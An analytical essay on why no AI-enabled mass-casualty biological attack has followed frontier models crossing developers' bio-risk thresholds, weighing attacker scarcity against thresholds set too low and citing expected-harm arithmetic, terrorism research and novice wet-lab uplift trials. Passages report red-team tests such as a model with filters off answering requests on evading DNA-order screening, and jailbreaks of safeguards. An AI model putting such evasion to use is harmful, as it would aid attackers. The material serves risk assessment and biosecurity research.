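# Scarcity of Motivated Mass-Casualty Attackers as an Explanation for the Absence of AI-Enabled Mass Harm

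## Thresholds crossed, no attack, and the possible reasons

Companies that build advanced AI models test whether the models could help someone kill large numbers of people, for example by guiding a user through making a biological weapon. Since 2025, two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have released models that they treat as able, or possibly able, to give such guidance. No known mass-casualty attack had followed by mid-2026. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published early that year, described AI-enabled biological attacks as something that had not yet happened. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* still treated an AI-aided pathogen as a future possibility, and reported that most AI leaders privately name it as their worst fear.

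A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate attack meant to kill or injure a large number of people, but writers on the subject set very different thresholds for "large". Legislators in California and New York count an AI risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). In a survey of 272 researchers that Axios reported on, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

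There are two main explanations for the absence of attacks. Some people attribute it to a shortage of motivated attackers, meaning people or groups who want to cause many deaths and are willing to act. Others think the companies set their danger thresholds too low, so models crossed them while still mostly harmless. The dispute matters in practice because some of these thresholds might one day determine when AI training has to stop.

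### What a threshold sets off

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government has said that extra measures become necessary. A risk threshold, by contrast, is an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, most companies chose capability thresholds for biology because abilities are easier to measure than risks. The Forum concedes that ability is a less direct guide to harm.

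A halt trigger is a condition that would require AI training to stop under a company policy, a law or an agreement between states. Anterola and colleagues cite a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, which found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve company policies. The biological thresholds have so far led to milder steps than a halt. The Forum recommends using them mainly to decide on further risk assessment or on safeguards, which are measures such as refusal training and filters that stop a model from giving dangerous help.

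According to the Forum's brief, Anthropic's lower threshold in May 2025 covered a model that could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers had to compare what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model and what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. They had to assume that the attacker had money and up to a year, but no special expertise at the start. The difference is the uplift, or the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with AI compared with other tools such as a search engine.

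OpenAI's "High" level covered models that could meaningfully help a novice create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google DeepMind's threshold covered models that could significantly assist an actor with few resources, and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Anthropic also had a higher level, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", covered models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could do the full engineering work without human intervention.

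The Forum admits that nobody has defined "significant" or "meaningful", so each developer uses its own judgement. The tests are written for an attacker who already has intent, meaning the wish and decision to carry out an attack as distinct from the ability to do so. They cover what a model would add, but not how many people would want the help.

### The record since May 2025

Anthropic announced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections on 22 May 2025 alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). The company's previous model had not needed them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required the protections, so the common claim that this was the moment a model crossed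 the threshold is an overstatement. Anthropic's policy includes a safety margin, requiring the stricter standard both when a model reaches a threshold and when the company cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 may have reached the threshold, or it may have been below it but within the margin.

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025, announcing in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the safety report published with the model, that it had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. This also looks like a precaution. In December 2025, as Transformer noted, OpenAI was still describing a later model, GPT-5.2, as "on the cusp" of helping novices create severe biological harm, which suggests that the company had not been sure in July.

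Anthropic's tone had changed by February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections. Transformer reported that the company based those protections on the model's demonstrated capabilities but said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

Anthropic's cards from the summer and autumn of 2026 use two labels, CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological ability. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains them. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty. It had reached the same result for Claude Mythos 5 in June and for Claude Opus 5, which it treated as CB-1, in July. Anthropic called the June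 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the newest models, was released on 9 November 2026 and did not trigger CB-2, according to its system card as reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic had given participants a research exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of 16 said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days unaided, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found persistent failures of judgement in the model. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell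 how high a number would have changed it.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated both High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for the Critical level in biology. In the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risk, Astra scores about 61% on a test of practical virology, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio found no step change over earlier models. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge and not what an ordinary user can get from it.

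Both companies' best models are therefore above the lower threshold and, in the companies' judgement, below the upper one. The companies make most of these judgements themselves. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that Anthropic's CB-2 decision relies heavily on labour-intensive human trials, and that the newest automated test for that threshold dates from May 2026, about three models earlier. The companies don't always wait for a model to cross a threshold before adding protections. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against both kinds of threat for Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had reached only CB-1.

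### Five explanations

At least five things could account for models above the lower line and no attack.

- Few motivated attackers. Hardly anyone wants mass deaths enough to act, so hardly anyone asks a model for this kind of help. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," the biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer.
- Thresholds set too low. The companies' tests put models over the line before the models could make a real difference to an attacker, a suspicion that trials with novices in laboratories have fed.
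- Practical barriers. These are the obstacles other than knowledge and intent: materials, equipment, hands-on laboratory skill, secrecy and delivery. The Frontier Model Forum itself accepts that information alone may not get anyone past them.
- Working safeguards. The models could help, but they refuse, or filters catch the exchange.
- Too little time. A serious plot can take a year or more, and the first precautionary ratings date only from mid-2025.

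All five reasons can be partly true, and they depend on one another. A filter that a determined expert would get past in a month may be enough to stop a few half-committed amateurs.

There is decent evidence that safeguards work, within limits. SecureBio tested Astra on a task about evading the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders, and every version with the full production safeguards refused every request. An early version with the outer filters switched off refused only 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. It designed the ASL-3 measures to block long chains of weapons-related help, not single facts that anyone can look up.

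Access also differs by product. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity must apply for Mythos. Safeguards also change over time. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85% because they were stopping harmless work, but kept the block on virology and toxicology.

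These safeguards don't apply to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Axios points out that a user can adapt such a model in private and use it without guardrails. If open-weight models can already give real help, safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI explain only part of the absence of attacks, and one of the other four explanations must account for the rest.

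Anthropic's threshold allowed the hypothetical attacker up to a year. Someone who started when Opus 4 came out and needed the full year would not have been ready until May 2026.

### Expected harm

A short formula helps to keep the explanations apart. Expected harm is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm done by a success. Anterola and colleagues write it, for one type of attack over one year, as

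E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance of success and h the average harm per success. N depends in turn on the attempt rate, the number of serious attempts per million people per year. In a world of eight billion people, an attempt rate of 0.001 gives eight attempts a year.

Because the factors multiply, one very small factor is enough to make the product small. The figures below are invented.

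| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factor is small | 10 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Almost nobody tries | 0.01 | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Almost every attempt fails | 10 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 |
| A success does little damage | 10 | 10% | 1 | 1 |

The last three rows have the same result for different reasons. A scarcity of attackers lowers the number of attempts. Practical barriers and safeguards mostly lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, though they can also deter attempts or limit the damage. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell which of these reasons explains it.

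The formula also shows that expected deaths can be high even when attempts are scarce. If attempts stay at 0.01 a year, or one a century, but a successful attack kills a million people, expected deaths return to 1,000 a year. Only one successful attack would be expected every thousand years, so decades without one would provide almost no evidence about the danger.

The short time elapsed is a different kind of explanation, because it changes none of the three factors. If successful attacks occur independently at a steady average of one every ten years, the chance of seeing none in eighteen months is about 86%. At an average of one a year, it is about 22%. A year and a half without a successful attack is therefore fair evidence against frequent successes but weak evidence against rare ones.

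Anterola and colleagues define AI's contribution as expected harm with AI minus expected harm without it. They also scale the harm by a factor that depends on how a developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public service, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights, since users can remove the safety layers. They fill in the formula with illustrative numbers for cyberattacks but not for biology, where they judge the evidence too thin to support a quantitative threshold. Past biological attacks also provide little basis for estimating the risk. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history.

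### Two meanings of "set too low"

The complaint that developers set their thresholds too low can mean two things, and people who make it do not always specify which.

The absence of an attack after a model crosses a threshold can mean that the threshold is too low as a measure of capability. A model can pass the tests, and its developer can declare the threshold crossed, even though a real attacker would do hardly better with the model than with a search engine. In the formula, the chance of success then barely changes, so uplift is close to zero however many people want to attack. Better tests or a higher threshold would fix this.

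The absence of an attack after a threshold is crossed can also mean that the threshold is too low as a measure of risk, even though the model does help attackers. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 10%, a tenfold increase that any sensible test should detect. If only one person per century makes a serious attempt, the expected rate of successful attacks rises from one in ten thousand years to one in a thousand. The test result would be accurate, but the risk may still be small, provided a successful attack would not cause enormous harm. Better testing would not change that, because the risk is small when so few people would use the help.

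Under this second meaning, the two main explanations largely coincide, because the threshold looks too low because attackers are scarce. They compete only under the first meaning, since a model that gives no useful help would enable no attacks even if many people wanted to commit mass murder.

Whether a threshold that is "too low" in either sense is a mistake depends on what the threshold is for. Anthropic deliberately acted early with Opus 4, and wrote that this let it develop and refine its protections before it needed them. If crossing a threshold early adds a filter, the filter uses some computing power and wrongly refuses some questions. If crossing it required a halt, the developer would have to stop training a model, and the same margin of caution would have a far larger downside than it did in May 2025.

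## The view that harm is absent because few people want mass deaths

The simplest explanation for the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks is that hardly anyone wants to carry one out. David Manheim told Transformer that people should begin by asking why there is so little terrorism of any kind, and he answered that most people are busy with other things. If he is right, even if a model could guide anyone through making a weapon, most of its users would have no use for that guidance.

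### People who can already do it

The main evidence comes from people who don't need AI to carry out a biological attack. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, and more people have advanced training in biology now than 25 years ago. Yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Georgetown researcher Steph Batalis concluded that people can have the skills for such an attack without wanting to carry one out.

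People with the necessary knowledge have not attacked even now and then, and attacks have not become more common as the number of such people has grown. This would not be so if ignorance were all that held attackers back. Something else must restrain trained biologists, and a chatbot that supplies only knowledge would not remove that restraint.

Something other than a lack of desire may be preventing attacks. A biologist who wanted to kill might lack the right equipment, or a laboratory where nobody would notice. Batalis herself said that with so few attacks in history, it is hard to tell whether knowledge is the barrier or something else is. The argument therefore depends on how many people could carry out an attack but don't want to.

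In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated thousands to tens of thousands. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. Each started from a large group and removed the people who lacked something they would need.

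| Step | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | About 100,000 in universities: 40,000 life-science faculty and 60,000 doctoral students | 400,000 to 700,000, including PhDs and technicians in industry |
| Skill | About 75% can do the basic genetic work; about a third could work out the harder method from published papers | 10% know how to do the hardest step, "booting up" an assembled genome |
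| Equipment | 20 to 30% have access to it | 1 laboratory in 10 has it |
| Long, unsupervised access | No filter | 1 person in 100 has it |
| Result | 6,000 to 10,000, or 1.5 to 3 times as many with the private sector | 40 to 70 |

Sharkey's starting figures come from official statistics, but most of the fractions in both columns are one expert's judgement. He also seems to have left out the 75% filter, because the 20,000 to 30,000 people he counts as technically capable are 20 to 30% of the whole 100,000. Including it would lower his final estimate to 5,000 to 7,500, a change that hardly matters at this level of precision.

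Olvera reports that the two men disagreed about how hard it is to boot up a genome and about whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. The second disagreement explains nearly all of the gap between their estimates. Montague is much stricter than Sharkey about skill but starts with several times as many people, so after filtering for skill and equipment he has 4,000 to 7,000 left, close to Sharkey's answer. He then keeps only one in a hundred, because the project would take hundreds of days and most people could not hide it for that long.

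How strongly the absence of known attempts suggests a lack of motive depends on whether Sharkey's or Montague's estimate of the number of able people is right. Suppose that each able person has the same small chance of making a serious attempt each year, and that serious attempts become known. The table below gives the chance of seeing none in ten years among 10,000 able people (the top of Sharkey's range for universities) and among 55 (the middle of Montague's range).

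| Yearly chance that an able person tries | No attempt in ten years, 10,000 people | No attempt in ten years, 55 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | practically zero | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | more than 99% |

If 10,000 people are able to carry out a mass-casualty attack, a decade without an attempt is strong evidence that far fewer than one in 10,000 of them makes an attempt in a given year. If only 55 people are able, the same decade is almost no evidence of how rare attempts are. Even if one in 1,000 of them tried each year, which would be an alarming rate in any large population, a decade without an attempt would still be more likely than not.

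Olvera uses the higher figure as a rough order of magnitude, and on that figure the argument based on people who already have the ability is good but limited. The absence of known attempts is compatible with one in 100,000 of those people making an attempt each year. If AI gave the same ability to a million more people who were equally inclined to use it, that rate would mean ten more attempts a year. An attempt that failed in private might also leave no trace.

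Montague's estimate is lower because it counts only people who could have a private laboratory for a year. That is also reassuring, because a chatbot can't give anyone a laboratory, and the requirement would still limit attacks after the models improved. But this is a practical barrier, and it would hold however many people wanted to kill.

### Four kinds of scarcity

People who say that motive is scarce may have any of four things in mind:

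- Few people want to kill.
- Few of those who want to kill want very many deaths.
- Few of those who want very many deaths would choose a biological weapon.
- Few of those who would choose one have the patience for months of work.

Each of the four claims narrows the group left by the previous one, so multiplying four modest fractions can give a tiny one. The claims also need separate evidence. Manheim's remark about busy people, for example, concerns whether people want to kill at all, so it doesn't help predict which weapon a committed killer would pick.

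AI answers to laboratory questions do not make anyone want to kill, but they could shorten the months of work an attack requires. A shorter and easier project might tempt people who would otherwise have bought a gun. Part of the apparent scarcity of motive is therefore a response to difficulty, and would shrink if attacks became easier.

### An audience rather than a massacre

The idea that most terrorists want fewer deaths than they could cause is half a century old. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), Brian Jenkins, then an analyst at RAND, argued that terrorists get their power from fear and publicity and mostly have no interest in killing on a vast scale. At a meeting in Los Alamos that year, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008), he said that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." His *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976) added that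 mass casualties could alienate the population. In 1985 he made the same argument about chemical and biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

His maxim fitted the groups of its day. Judith Miller's *Catastrophe Update* lists the IRA, the Basque group ETA, Italy's Red Brigades, Germany's Red Army Faction and a few Palestinian organisations, none of which had killed in large numbers by 1975. Almost twenty years later Bruce Hoffman, who had also worked at RAND, challenged the maxim.

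Jenkins himself eventually revised this view in *The New Age of Terrorism*, a 2006 chapter. He explained that the earlier groups had held back partly out of a sense of morality and partly because they wanted to keep their members together, keep their supporters and avoid a crackdown. These restraints weakened as conflicts dragged on, squeamish members left, and religious fanaticism and ethnic hatred replaced political programmes. The worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands on 11 September 2001. Jenkins now wrote that many terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead", and that jihadists seemed ready to murder millions if necessary.

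That is a large concession, since people still quote him for the opposite view, but he did not abandon that view entirely. He thought that some terrorists still operated below their capacity and that even the most fanatical argued among themselves about how many Muslim deaths were acceptable. The number of terrorist organisations had not grown in 10 or 20 years. Many of the attacks that experts had feared in the 1970s, including attacks on agriculture and the sabotage of nuclear reactors, had never happened.

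Jenkins also complained that analysts had once studied an enemy's intentions and capabilities, but after 2001 more often began with a weakness, imagined a terrorist who would exploit it and worked out the worst case. He wrote that such a scenario tends to pass from possible to probable, then to inevitable and imminent, without any new facts about terrorists. This approach bears on the AI thresholds because the developers' tests also take the attacker's intent as given. Jenkins found that when analysts played the terrorists in exercises and planned the operations themselves, the range of likely attacks narrowed because many options looked less attractive.

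In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further than Jenkins, arguing that people mostly join terrorist groups for belonging and status rather than for the political programme or the killing. He draws on work by the political scientist Max Abrahms, who pointed out that such groups serve their declared aims badly. They seldom win, they reject compromises that would give them much of what they ask for, and they fight rivals with identical programmes. Of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, only 4% obtained their strategic demands. Members who wanted results would presumably have tried something else or left.

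Gwern's companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, applies the same reasoning to deaths. Of the more than 19,000 attacks between 1968 and 2004 in one database, only about 35% injured anybody. Simple ways of killing more people have always existed, and organised groups with money and years to prepare have mostly ignored them. Gwern says that one group might do so out of stupidity, but hardly all of them for centuries. He concludes that killing is not these groups' main goal.

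The 35% figure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it measures outcomes, and some of the attacks that injured nobody must have been failures by people who wanted to cause harm. The theory also explains groups better than individuals. Gwern's own comparison is with lone mass murderers, several of whom killed dozens of people in a day with very little preparation. They plainly wanted deaths and were not seeking companionship.

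The argument about audiences also has a gap, because wanting attention gives attackers a reason to avoid massacres but not biological weapons. The anthrax letters killed five people, and Gwern remembers them at least doubling the terror that followed 11 September. Jenkins wrote in 1975 that almost any act associated with the word "nuclear" would produce enormous fear, and he allowed that the act might be a hoax. If his reasoning is right, we should expect scares and small incidents, with few deaths.

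### Why a killer would choose another weapon

Olvera argues that biological attacks are rare because the weapons are hard to make and don't work well as weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and protecting one's own side would take a vaccination programme, which is hard to hide. She argues that people who want to do harm still weigh advantages and disadvantages, and that for almost any goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable.

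Al Mauroni makes the same point more impatiently in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He asks why a disturbed loner would struggle with a pathogen when he could buy a semi-automatic rifle and attack a shopping mall. He also challenges anyone worried about AI-assisted bioterrorism to name an existing terrorist group with such aims. He praises a 2005 study in which Milton Leitenberg found that writers on bioterrorism generally relied on spurious statistics and grossly exaggerated how feasible it was to produce the agents.

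Some of the evidence comes from an article by Peter Bergen, a historian of al-Qaeda, in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the West Point military academy. Terrorists have mostly kept to familiar methods that need little skill. Omar Mateen, who shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, had no training from any terrorist group. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held solely responsible for the anthrax letters, was one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers. The letters killed about a tenth as many people, so someone choosing between the two methods by the number of deaths would have chosen the shooting.

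Olvera argues that AI does not change this comparison, because it makes the alternatives easier as well as biology, and help with planning and logistics is as useful to a bomber as to anyone else. A study that Bergen describes supports her argument. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. They had intent and access to AI, and they used it to get better at what they already did. None of this use involved weapons of mass destruction.

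The cost-benefit argument assumes that the attacker cares who dies and when. Most attackers do, whether they are fighting for territory or a faith, or acting on a grudge against particular people. For someone who simply wants as many deaths as possible, a weapon that spreads out of control has no obvious drawback except the danger to himself. The argument therefore applies mainly to ordinary terrorists, who were never likely to attempt a pandemic, and much less to the rare person who would.

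This view also fits contagious agents better than noncontagious ones. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, and the 2001 anthrax letters went to chosen journalists and members of Congress. An attacker can aim a noncontagious agent at particular people, but it lacks the spread that makes a pandemic so deadly.

Olvera thinks the calculation could change. A pathogen that singled out people by ancestry or sex, if anyone could ever make one, would be easier to aim and might attract new users. Large economic upheavals could make more people angry enough to consider an attack. Automated laboratories could lower the skill required.

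### Months of work

Even a person who preferred a biological weapon would have to stick with the plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is skeptical of the scarcity view, but he acknowledges in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that a process lasting months may demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have, even with an AI to walk them through it. He adds that the weapons may infect their user and don't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He calls the gap between a model's usefulness and anyone's inclination to use it the best objection to his own fears.

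The lone killers Gwern describes fit this pattern. A South Korean policeman who killed more than 50 people in 1982 began his attack after a drunken argument with his girlfriend. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, did prepare for months, and Gwern treats him as close to an exception. That preparation went into a bomb that killed eight people, and he shot the other 69.

Groups are more patient than loners. The attacks of 11 September took years to prepare and, as Amodei points out, ideological terrorists often put in a great deal of time and effort. It is therefore loners who lack patience, and they also have the most to gain from an AI tutor.

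### Careers to lose

A serious objection to taking comfort from biologists' restraint is that they may not be representative. Amodei writes that the person able to release a plague is probably highly educated, with "a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality, and a lot to lose". Years of training select for people who plan ahead and stay out of trouble. Their restraint may therefore be poor evidence of how people without such careers would act if AI gave them the ability to release a plague. The rate at which the 10,000 biologists in the table above make attempts need not be the rate for anyone else.

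Defenders of the scarcity view can reply that educated people turn to violence more readily than this suggests. Bergen and Swati Pandey examined 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks between 1993 and 2005. All the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog looked at 335 terrorists of various ideologies and found that, among those who had attended university, engineering was by far the most common subject. Good prospects didn't keep these people from violence. Yet the plotters of the five attacks Bergen and Pandey studied used bombs and aeroplanes, despite their technical education.

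This helps only partly, because engineers are not virologists, and a sample drawn from five major attacks will contain more competent people than terrorism as a whole. Bergen himself finds terrorists' education worrying because it means some of them could use AI and synthetic biology. He thinks past groups failed to build true weapons of mass destruction because the barriers were so high, and he expects AI to lower them. A few educated people have already shown interest in such weapons. In 2025 the Indian authorities arrested a doctor linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch who was carrying material for making ricin, a poison, but had not used it.

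A better reply to the objection is that people with no career or degree can already kill many people, because using a rifle or a truck takes little skill, yet very few do. This is direct evidence about the people the objection concerns, and it suggests that they too are overwhelmingly unwilling to commit mass murder, even though they have little to lose. Some danger remains, because such attacks do happen. A supporter of the Islamic State killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. The few people willing to commit such attacks have so far preferred quick methods.

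The biologists' record can't provide a number for people without training, so that number has to come from other sources, such as the case histories and expert judgement used in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

The objection is much weaker for trained people, who worry specialists most. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer feared a sophisticated attacker more than a novice, because they thought a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person bent on harm. Such a postdoc would already belong to the trained group, as Ivins did, and that group has carried out very few known attacks.

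## The view that the thresholds were set too low

If the models give an attacker little practical help, that is enough to explain why no attack has followed, without a theory about motives. People who take this view accept that models answer hard biology questions well. But they doubt that this brings a beginner much closer to a weapon, because much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work and most of the early tests were written.

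Transformer describes two of the most common tests as essentially multiple-choice quizzes, one on biological protocols and the other on hazardous knowledge. Leading models scored almost perfectly on them as early as 2023. In spring 2025 SecureBio introduced a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its troubleshooting questions stump expert virologists even when they can search the internet. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialities.

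That score is the best evidence against the view that the models have only textbook knowledge. SecureBio designed the test to probe tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how people pick up through practice, and the result shocked its own researchers. One of them, Jasper Götting, came to suspect that people call this knowledge tacit because, unlike a model, they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them.

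### Why a test score may not carry over

Even so, experts had written the questions that o3 answered. They had already noticed the problem, picked out the details that mattered and described them in the right terms. A beginner whose experiment has failed has to do all of that before the model can help.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what the testers measured in any AI safety test and which claims that measurement supports. The virology result supports the claim that o3 could troubleshoot on paper, but not the claim that a person with o3 could do the lab work.

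Work in a real wet lab, where people handle physical samples rather than work on a computer, is also messier than most test material. Scientists deal every day with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which a test built from pictures chosen for scientific papers may miss. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks partly for this reason.

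Some of the work also takes manual skill, such as holding a pipette steady or keeping a culture free of contamination, which a written answer cannot supply. Until 2025 there was hardly any public evidence on how much this matters.

### The Active Site trial

The largest public experiment so far took place between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it in detail. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

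The study recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges.

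Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring liquids with a pipette, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received only an objective for each task, with no instruction in how to achieve it, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

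The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which involved cells, DNA and the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. Cell culture came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task widened to 79.7% against 62.5% and was significant. People with AI also finished it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

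So few people finished the central tasks that the comparison is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI having cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or having more than doubled them. The planners had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

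Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They conclude that the models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures" but did bring a modest benefit. They also warn against reading the result as a worst-case estimate.

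The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't rule out uplift. A model that doubled an attacker's chance of success would double the expected harm, and this trial would probably not have detected that effect. The trial does provide evidence against the fear that a chatbot turns beginners into competent virologists.

The trial removes most of the rival explanations, which makes it especially useful to people who think the thresholds were too low. The organisers paid the participants, so nobody lacked a motive. They also turned off the AI's filters and provided the laboratory and materials, and no one had to hide. Still, only about one participant in twenty finished. The remaining obstacles were skill and time, and AI did little to overcome them.

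The short duration may have mattered a good deal. Participants had 39 half-day sessions, a total of 156 hours or roughly four working weeks, whereas Anthropic's threshold allowed a year. The trial also barred them from studying the subject outside the sessions, a restriction no real attacker would follow.

One result also counts against the view that lack of skill is what protects us. Five beginners, or one in fifteen, completed the central tasks in the equivalent of a month using only the internet. Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, and they caution that participants might not manage to set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. But if some beginners can get that far, a shortage of basic skill can hardly be what holds back people with years of training.

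### What forecasters made of it

The result surprised most specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of it from 77 people: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

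They had also asked how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. This includes accidents as well as attacks. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That change is small for such a surprising result. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold advantage in the laboratory only about doubled the estimated risk. Most of them evidently thought that much besides novices' lack of laboratory skill keeps a capable model from leading to a catastrophe.

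### Other trials published in 2026

Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had expert scores for comparison, and on three of those, novices with AI beat experts without it, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

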